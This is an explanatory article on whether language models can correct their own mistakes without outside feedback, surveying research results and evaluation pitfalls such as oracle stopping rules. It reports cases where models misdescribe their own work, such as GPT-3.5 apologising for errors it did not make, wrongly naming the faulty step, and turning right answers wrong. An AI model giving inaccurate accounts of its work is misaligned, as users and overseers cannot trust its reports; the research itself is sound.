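# Can language models find and correct their own mistakes without outside help?

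## What is self-correction without external feedback?

In research on large language models, self-correction means having a model review its own answer and then revise it. A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models make mistakes, such as a wrong sum or an invented citation, so people often ask them to check their work. A user may type "are you sure?", or a developer may build a review step into the software.

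A model reviewing its own answer sometimes has new information, such as an error message from a program that crashed, but often it has none. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the second case *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer using only the question, its earlier output and what it already knows. They focused on this case because good outside feedback is often unavailable in real use.

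### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the context, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token answer takes 300 of these steps, and each step depends on the tokens produced before it.

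The simplest way to pick is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so that the same context yields the same text every time. Most systems use sampling instead: they draw a token at random according to the probabilities. "The" would then come up in about a third of draws, and two runs of one question can end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the top choice. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities:

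$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this gives the numbers above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. This matters for self-correction because a second attempt may differ from the first by chance, without the model having found any error.

The text that a user gives a model is called a prompt. In a chat, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) usually come first, followed by alternating user and assistant turns. Anthropic trains its models on this alternation, and developers who use them send the earlier turns with each new request. So when a user writes "check that again", the model receives the whole conversation as its prompt, including its own first answer, and continues from there.

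An early mistake therefore stays in the text from which the model predicts everything that follows. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences with yes-or-no questions too hard for a model to settle in a single step. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it said no and claimed in support that 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime, and the product is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 divides 9677. The false factorisation was a natural continuation of an answer that began with the wrong verdict. Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 began with a plain yes or no about 96% of the time. In fresh conversations, it rejected 87% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. A higher temperature made little difference.

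A model's earlier mistakes also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns, and edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost always right at turn 100 when the history had no errors. The paper suggests that models, because they are trained to produce likely continuations, tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

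Initial confidence does not reliably protect a model from being misled by earlier mistakes in its context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without mistakes in the earlier assistant turns. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two success rates were fairly closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was 0.13, which could not be distinguished from zero, so the model could not be relied on to solve a problem after earlier mistakes just because it normally solved it. A model reviewing its own work is in a similar position, since its context already contains reasoning in support of the answer under review.

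### Answer, critique, revision

In the usual procedure, the model answers the question, critiques its answer, and then answers again using the critique. Each step has its own prompt. The prompt for the critique might be, for example, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The cycle can then repeat. Some methods skip the written critique and prompt the model for a better answer straight away. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, calls this direct refinement.

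To repair a wrong answer this way, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and fix it. It can do one of these and fail at another. Huang and colleagues include several full transcripts from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, and two of them show this process on grade-school arithmetic.

In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not show up. She has invited 16 people, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which accounted for the absentees twice and gave 9 bags for $18. When it reviewed its answer, it calculated 16 × 3/4 = 12 bags and got the correct total of $24. But its critique misidentified the mistake as the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is exactly what the question says.

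In the other problem, the review instead turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated $2.50 a day and $75 in total. Given the same review prompt, it then said it had made a mistake. It correctly noted that a pack of four lasts two days and that the daily cost is $2.50, but it multiplied this cost by the 15 packs Terry needs instead of by the 30 days, and changed its final answer to $37.50.

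A review can end in four ways:

- right stays right
- right becomes wrong (the yogurts)
- wrong becomes right (the gift bags)
- wrong stays wrong, whether the model leaves the answer alone or swaps it for another wrong one

The wording of a review can be misleading about which of these has happened. In a third transcript, about counting sheep, GPT-3.5 began its review by apologizing for its mistake, then redid the same calculation and got the same correct total of 260.

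A round of review changes a model's accuracy only by turning wrong answers right or right answers wrong. The *error correction rate* $c$ is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and the *error introduction rate* $i$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a fraction $a$ of the answers was right before the review, accuracy changes by $(1-a)c - ai$. For example, if a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, a review that corrects half of its wrong answers gains 5 right answers. If the same review makes 6% of the right answers wrong, it loses 5.4 on average, so accuracy falls. For a given error correction rate, the more accurate a model is at the start, the lower its error introduction rate must be for the review to help.

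### Where the idea came from

Self-correction in language models is inspired by the way people work. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona described in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* how a person reaches a first solution, gets feedback from reflection or another source, and revises until the answer is right. It is less obvious that this should work for a language model, since we might expect a model that can detect a wrong answer not to give it in the first place.

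Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) raised this puzzle in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and offered a reply that much later work took as its starting point: "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." They compared it to a familiar idea in the theory of computation, that checking a proposed solution can be much easier than finding one. One of their test tasks, 3-SAT, is an example. The model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a choice may take a long search, but a single clause that does not hold is enough to show that a proposed choice fails. It is much less clear that a word problem about yogurts is easier to check than to solve, because the natural way to check it is to work it through again, with much the same chance of making a mistake.

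The OpenAI team mainly wanted to help human evaluators spot flaws in summaries, and they trained their models on many human-written critiques and revisions. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision added this. Only the larger models improved their own summaries by using their own critiques. But generating eight new summaries and keeping the one the model rated best worked about as well, so it is hard to credit the gain to critique in particular.

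Three methods published in 2023 dropped the special training and relied on prompts.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, with all earlier drafts and feedback still in its context. Worked examples in the prompts show the model how to give specific, actionable feedback, such as a suggestion to replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N with the formula N(N+1)/2. The process stops when the model's feedback is that no more changes are needed, or after four rounds.

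*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), mainly for agents that carry out tasks on web pages by clicking and typing. The model criticises its output, then uses the criticism to improve it. In one arithmetic example, it corrects a family's total income from $30,000 to $45,000 after finding that it had counted only the mother's salary. On reasoning tests, the model was allowed up to two rounds, and the loop ended as soon as its answer matched the correct one, a stopping rule that requires the answer key.

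Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) works across repeated attempts at the same task. An Actor makes an attempt, an Evaluator scores it, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a written lesson. On the next attempt, the Actor's context includes the last few lessons, usually one to three.

### Feedback from inside and outside the model

These methods look similar, but their feedback comes from different sources. *Internal feedback* is feedback the model produces by itself, such as a critique or an estimate of its confidence. *External feedback* is information about an answer's quality that comes from outside the model. Kamoi and colleagues list many sources, including code interpreters, proof assistants, search engines, human reviewers, stronger models and the correct answers.

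Self-Refine, as described above, uses internal feedback. Reflexion doesn't fit one category, because its Evaluator changes with the task. In question answering, the Evaluator compares the Actor's answer with the correct one. In a simulated household, a hand-written rule can trigger reflection when the agent keeps repeating an action with the same result or takes more than 30 actions. In another version, a language model decides instead. For programming, the model can write its own tests, but running them provides external feedback because it shows what the code actually does, which the model could otherwise only guess.

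External sources also differ in whether they are available in real use. A programmer can run code through an interpreter, but someone who asks a model a question because they don't know the answer has no answer key. An *oracle signal* is information that derives from the correct answer and reaches the correction process, but would be unavailable in real use. It can be easy to miss. In RCI, for example, the model never sees the correct answer, but the stopping rule uses it to end revision once the model's answer is right.

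Feedback from a second model also counts as external. Kamoi and colleagues treat such cases separately because improvement with a second model's help doesn't show whether the first model can improve its own answers. The second model may supply information that the first lacks.

*Self-consistency* means sampling several answers to one question and taking the most common. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for questions that need several steps of reasoning. It also needs no outside information, but the model never reviews or rewrites anything, so Kamoi and colleagues treat it as a competing method rather than a form of self-correction. The two methods compete partly on how much computation they use. A plain answer takes one call to the model, one round of critique and revision takes three, and two rounds take five. With the same number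 of calls, self-consistency could sample three or five independent answers and take the most common.

A *reasoning model* is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It can draft, check and revise within that chain, so it is harder to tell where the first answer ends and the correction begins. Reasoning models may also be less affected by their own earlier mistakes. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so the models may have been ignoring them rather than correcting them.

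## Do models give better answers when asked to review their own work?

The first studies of models reviewing their own answers without outside help, from 2023 and early 2024, mostly found that review made the answers worse. With newer models the harm is usually smaller, and review now produces large gains on some planning puzzles.

### The first tests on reasoning questions

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on three sets of questions where earlier papers had reported success. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They also took 100 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer combines several facts, and had the models answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all of these questions. To save money, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 answered a random sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger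 sets. The models went through up to two rounds of critique and revision, and had to decide for themselves whether to keep their earlier answers.

| Model | Questions | First answer (%) | After one round (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
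| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

After two rounds of review, every model was less accurate than before on every question set tested. GPT-4 answered 178 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, down from 191. GPT-3.5 barely changed on GSM8K, but it lost half its score on CommonSenseQA in a single round. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards another option.

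The wording of the request may have added to the loss of accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the prompt from the gift-bag example, which tells the model to find problems with its answer and so presumes that there are some. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 with a more neutral prompt, which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and with two other wordings. None of the prompts raised accuracy above that of the first answers, but the losses varied a lot. After one round of review on GSM8K, Llama-2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the prompt.

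The mildest prompt given to GPT-4-Turbo only asked it to verify its answer and explain. After two rounds, it scored 91.0% on GSM8K and 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each score is one question out of 200 lower than for its first answers, a difference that could easily be chance. So for the stronger models, the experiments give better evidence that review didn't help than that it did harm. The same paper also attributed earlier reports of success to hidden use of the correct answers and to unfair comparisons.

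### GPT-4 as its own checker

GPT-4 already solved almost all of GSM8K, which left few errors to correct. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave it harder tasks, with 100 problems of each kind. They chose tasks where a short program can check any proposed solution.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number exactly once. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 proposed 6 / (1 / 4), which equals 24 but uses only one of the 1s. A correct answer is 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. In graph colouring, the model gets a list of points and the lines between them, and must give each point one of a few colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A program can check a colouring just by going through the lines one by one.

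In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves to turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Each move has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle, but the normal names for actions and properties are replaced with unrelated words, such as "succumb", so common sense about blocks doesn't help.

GPT-4 first proposed a solution, then checked in a separate query whether it was correct. If GPT-4 judged the solution correct, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the next prompt included its critique and all the earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds.

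The researchers then replaced GPT-4's check with a *sound verifier*, a program that accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one. This feedback is external, but the program checks each solution against the problem rather than an answer key, so people could use it in practice. The researchers also tried resampling, in which they gave GPT-4 the same question repeatedly, with no critique or record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer.

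| Task | One attempt (%) | GPT-4 checks itself (%) | Sound verifier names the first error (%) | Resampling, up to 15 attempts (%) | Resampling, up to 25 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Accuracy on graph colouring fell sharply because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct, and it rejected 113 of those 118 (95.8%). It also accepted 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, whereas rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. In the loop, a checker with GPT-4's error rates discards nearly all the colourings that were right on the first attempt and asks for new ones. Most of the new ones are wrong, and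 the checker will probably reject any correct one too. If GPT-4 accepted nothing in 15 rounds, its last attempt counted as the answer.

False rejections may not explain the whole drop. If each new attempt had been as good as the first, and GPT-4 had judged it with the error rates above, a rough calculation puts the final accuracy at about 13%, not 2%. GPT-4 may have judged its own new attempts less accurately than the colourings in the separate test, but Stechly and colleagues also report that its later attempts were worse. Its critiques are a likely reason. Typically, GPT-4 picked two points of the same colour and wrongly stated that a line joined them. It made this error for 72 of 100 correct colourings. In the loop, the next prompt included each of these nonexistent faults as something to fix.

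On Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15.5% of correct plans, and the self-checking loop raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. Self-checking therefore worked in one case even in the paper best known for showing that it fails, although the sound verifier did much better.

The checking prompt also mattered. In a further experiment, GPT-4 had to reason step by step before giving a verdict. On the Game of 24, the share of correct verdicts rose from 87% to 99%, and the loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. This took 17 times as many output tokens. On graph colouring, the same change cut false rejections to 60%, but the loop solved none of the problems.

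With a sound verifier, the details of the feedback usually made little difference. GPT-4 solved about as many Game of 24 and graph colouring problems when the feedback was only that its answer was wrong as when it identified the first error. On Blocksworld, however, it solved 60% with the basic feedback and 87% when the first error was identified. Resampling without feedback did as well as the critique loop on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. On the Game of 24, it did somewhat worse at 15 attempts but caught up at 25. Resampling also keeps prompts short, so extra attempts take little compute. Most of the benefit therefore came from making many guesses and reliably picking out a correct one. Without the verifier, taking the most common of 15 answers was hardly better than a single attempt.

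### Newer models on ordinary questions

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a much broader comparison. It covers eleven methods: four in which the model works alone, four that add outside help such as web search, and three that need extra training. The models include Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The questions come from seven datasets, with about 100 from each. The table shows the average accuracy of a plain answer and how many percentage points it changes with each method in which the model works alone. In Chain-of-Verification, one of these methods, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them and revises the draft.

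| Dataset | Plain answer (%) | RCI | Chain-of-Verification | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +4.7 | −11.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | −3.7 | −1.4 | +1.1 | −16.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6 | +1.4 | +18.9 | +22.1 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 | −18.8 |
| AQUA (maths word problems) | 61.2 | +5.9 | +9.9 | +8.2 | −12.9 |
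| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +6.7 | −10.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7 | −5.3 | +4.3 | not tested | not tested |

RCI is the closest match to the 2023 experiments, since Huang and colleagues took most of their prompts from it. It now makes almost no difference on GSM8K and lowers accuracy on CommonSenseQA by a few points, far less than GPT-3.5's fall to 38.1%. Reflexion raised accuracy on all six datasets when it could use outside tools, but lowered it on five of them when it couldn't.

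The gains for Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification are harder to interpret. The largest by far are on GPQA, where plain answers scored 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score below that suggests something went wrong with the first prompt or the scoring, in which case any second attempt could easily improve on it. The gains on the other datasets are smaller but don't have this problem.

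Tie and colleagues also counted changes in both directions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, AQUA and HotpotQA. Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, review raises accuracy if the model starts below about 84% and lowers it if the model starts above that. This fits their finding that DeepSeek-V3, which started with some of the highest scores, gained very little.

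Review also takes more computation. On a sample of 150 MATH problems, a plain answer used 791 tokens on average and was right 68.5% of the time. Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens and reached 75.0%. Reflexion without tools reached 72.8%, with an average of 3.5 calls to the model. The main comparison was with plain answers and with answers that spelled out their reasoning, not with self-consistency, so it doesn't show whether using the extra computation to generate more samples would have worked better.

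Problems with scoring can make review look better or worse than it is. Grading software looks for a final answer in the model's text and marks the response wrong if it finds none. If the first response is cut off before it gives a final answer and the second isn't, measured accuracy goes up even if the model has corrected nothing. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated such cases from real changes of answer on GSM8K, MATH and other tests, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, Gemma-4-12B and two much larger models.

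Where the software often failed to read the first answer, these formatting effects were larger than the effects of real changes to the answers. Changing the prompt could turn an apparent gain into an apparent loss on the same model and task. Among readable answers, review barely changed the accuracy of the models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The smallest models changed their answers much more often, frequently for the worse. For the two largest models, real changes had no net effect in any of five tests, although measured accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. Some of the losses in older studies may also be formatting failures, though the yogurt transcript shows that models sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one.

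In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a correlation supports a causal claim. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. But the same model scored 81.6% on GSM8K without review in CorrectBench, so its first answers in Zhang's test were probably far worse than it could have given.

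The BoolQ results are a better guide, because most of the models started from high scores. Zhang also tried five review prompts on eleven models on BoolQ, keeping the first answers fixed. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral prompt, and pressing the models to switch spoiled more answers than it corrected. Huang and colleagues found similar results when they varied their prompts in 2023.

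All of these tests have short answers that are either right or wrong. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) added essays and legal questions to a set of 1,000 difficult problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and a response passed only if it met every requirement. The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns to improve their responses without guidance.

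When newer models reviewed their own answers on RefineBench, their pass rates changed little, by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. The models had room to improve. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 20.8% alone, but 98.4% when each new prompt listed the requirements it had missed. Newer models can still gain from review on other problems, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

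### Planning and graph colouring on newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that averages over many kinds of question can hide large differences between tasks. On Blocksworld, for example, GPT-4 had already gained from checking its own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with models from October 2024. Each model proposed a plan, checked it and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when it checked each plan five times and took the majority verdict. With a program that checked the plans perfectly, it would have reached 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

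Gemini also improved from 22.3% to 37.8% on a version of Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had fallen from 4% to zero. Familiarity with ordinary blocks therefore can't fully explain the gains.

Much of the improvement came from the way the researchers asked for the check. They gave the model the rules of the puzzle and told it to look up the preconditions for each move, decide whether they held and write down the resulting state. On a harder set with up to seven blocks, self-critique with this prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. With the same model and loop, but a prompt that only asked for a step-by-step check of the plan, accuracy went from 56.1% to 57.5%. Testing only the vaguer prompt would have made self-critique look nearly useless. The planning prompts also included 16 worked examples, so newer models are only part of the reason Bohnet and colleagues found larger gains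 than those in the GPT-4 study.

Graph colouring has been only partly retested. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, asked reasoning models to colour eight-point graphs using four colours, or to say that it was impossible. On 500 graphs, each tried five times, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting made no errors when the prompt described the task in mathematical terms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the graphs that had a solution.

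For nearly all of the models, most errors were claims that a solvable graph had no solution. Many of these errors came from inventing a line, the same kind of mistake that GPT-4 had made as a checker. With the mathematical wording, DeepSeek-R1 made 39 of these false claims, and 33 of them would have been true if the lines it invented had existed. But this experiment tested how well the models solve the problem, not how well they judge finished colourings or revise their own.

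No one appears to have rerun the self-checking loops for graph colouring and the Game of 24 on current models, so it is unknown whether a model that rarely invents lines would now gain from checking its own colourings, as Gemini did from checking its plans. The broad evaluations also leave out the leading closed models of 2026.

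## Where did the early reported gains come from?

Kim and colleagues reported in 2023 that RCI raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on GSM8K and about 15 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues used mostly the same prompts on the same two question sets and found that review made GPT-3.5 less accurate. The main difference is that RCI used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. An evaluation can also make self-correction look more effective than it is by starting from a poor first prompt or by comparing it with methods that use less computation.

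### Stopping at the right answer

The model never revises a right answer under RCI's stopping rule or in Reflexion's question-answering tests. Its error introduction rate is therefore zero even if it judges its own work poorly, and accuracy can only rise or stay the same.

Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with this oracle signal and then without it:

| Model | Questions | First answer (%) | Review with oracle stopping (%) | Review without it (%) |
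|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the stopping rule changes accuracy by 48 points. The size of the effect depends on how readily a model changes its answers, since a model that never changed an answer would show neither the gain nor the loss. Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version almost always judged its first answer correct.

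They then calculated what would happen if random guessing replaced the model's revisions. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. If the first answer is wrong, four options remain, and a random pick among them is right a quarter of the time. If that pick is wrong too, three remain. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, two rounds of guessing give:

$$75.8 + \frac{24.2}{4} = 81.85, \qquad 81.85 + \frac{18.15}{3} = 87.9$$

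For GPT-3.5, guessing reaches 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for the model's own revisions. For GPT-4, guessing does better than the model's revisions, at 91.0% compared with 85.5%. After four rounds, guessing gets every question right. Guessing has an advantage because it never repeats a rejected option, whereas a model can stick to its first answer. Still, under this stopping rule, guessing without reading the question would count as successful self-correction.

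Random guessing is hopeless on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, but the rule still favours review. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for this case. If each round corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and leaves every right answer alone, a starting accuracy of $a_0$ becomes, after $t$ rounds,

$$a_t = 1-(1-c)^t(1-a_0)$$

This approaches 100% for any $c$ above zero. For example, a model that starts at 50% and corrects a tenth of its wrong answers each round reaches 83% after ten rounds. If it also made a tenth of its right answers wrong each round, it would stay at 50%. The formula assumes that $c$ is the same in every round, but the easy corrections probably come first, so real gains would level off sooner.

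The oracle signal also helps some models more than others. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models that were told only whether their first answer was right. All five did better than with ordinary self-reflection, by 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The weaker models benefited mainly by keeping more of their right answers.

### Instructions missing from the first prompt

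Self-Refine achieved its best-known results without an answer key. Its large gains came on tasks such as rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, where GPT-4's score rose from 3.8 to 36.2. The first prompt matters a lot on tasks like these. On maths, where it had no outside signal, Self-Refine gained almost nothing. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) lists GPT-3.5's score as 64.1% both before and after, while GPT-4's rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

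Huang and colleagues examined one of them, CommonGen-Hard, in which the model gets 20 to 30 concepts and has to write a coherent text that uses them. The score is the percentage of concepts that appear. Self-Refine's first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but its feedback step checked for missing concepts and instructed the model to add them. Huang and colleagues moved this requirement into the first prompt by asking for a text including "ALL" of the concepts.

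| First prompt | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine's prompt, published result | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Self-Refine's prompt, rerun on GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| New prompt asking for all the concepts | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One call with the new prompt scored higher than seven calls with the old procedure, and applying Self-Refine's feedback to the draft from the new prompt lowered its score. Huang and colleagues had written the new prompt casually and had not tuned it. They also had to regenerate some of the old procedure's outputs because of formatting problems.

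The experiment shows that much of the reported gain came from explaining the task to the model late, but it doesn't show that feedback is useless for writing. Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere. Some of Self-Refine's other first prompts contained worked examples with the wrong target labels, while its review prompts were correct. In several studies of harmful text, the review prompt included an instruction to remove harmful content, but the first prompt had no instruction to avoid it.

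In that last case, Huang and colleagues are more sympathetic to review. It may be hard to write a first prompt that rules out every risk, and easier to spot a particular problem in a draft. They ask for equal effort on the first prompt and the review prompt, so that any remaining gain comes from seeing the draft.

### More answers for one method than for the other

In another group of methods, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues reported that this procedure, called multi-agent debate, substantially improved reasoning. Their test used 100 questions from GSM8K. Huang and colleagues repeated it on the full dataset with the same prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate.

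Three copies that answer once and then revise twice produce nine responses per question. The original comparison was with a majority vote over three. Huang and colleagues added votes over six and nine:

| Responses per question | Self-consistency (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate compares well with a single answer, which scored 76.7%, and is marginally better than a vote over three answers. But when both methods use nine responses, debate scores 5.2 points lower than self-consistency. That gap is unlikely to be chance, since the single-answer score had a standard deviation of only 0.91 points over nine runs.

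Huang and colleagues suggest that debate is a kind of vote, in which the copies settle on a common answer by reading one another's text. On this view, its gain over a single answer comes from having several attempts, and the discussion adds little. The experiment covers only one model and one set of arithmetic problems, so it can't rule out that debate helps elsewhere. But it does show that comparisons need to count responses, or better, tokens, because a long critique takes more computation than a short answer.

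### Three research questions

The 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues argues that much of the confusion came from papers that asked only whether models can self-correct. The survey separates three questions, each of which needs a different experiment:

| Question | First answer | Information used in review | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its best first answers by itself? | As good as the model can make it | Nothing from outside | The first answer |
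| Can it improve them with outside information? | As good as possible, using the same tools and training where they can help | Sources available in real use | The first answer |
| Is the final answer better than other methods would give? | May be weak | Sources available in real use | Strong alternatives at similar cost |

If a system looks up facts on the web only when it reviews its draft, its final answer may be more accurate because it could search, and it could have searched before writing the draft. Such an experiment can address the third question but not the second. Running code is different, because a program has to exist before anyone can run it. Kamoi and colleagues therefore accept code execution as fair help for a reviewer even if the first attempt didn't have it.

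Their checklist requires every paper to state which question it addresses, avoid oracle signals, and report how much training data and computation it used. Papers that claim to improve first answers must also use strong prompts to generate those answers. If researchers train a model to revise, they should also train it to give first answers, as far as possible. The checklist recommends measuring the feedback directly, for example by how accurately it detects errors, because final accuracy alone doesn't show whether the critiques were good.

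By these standards, the survey found no convincing evidence that prompted models could improve their best first answers on general tasks. It made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as listing names, where the model can check each name separately.

### Subtler leaks in newer papers

Newer papers often report oracle results openly, but access to the correct answers can still affect results in less obvious ways. In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on their own reflections. In the main tests, a model revised an answer only if checking it against the reference answer had shown it was wrong. The paper calls this feedback from the environment, but a person asking such a question would have no environment to supply it.

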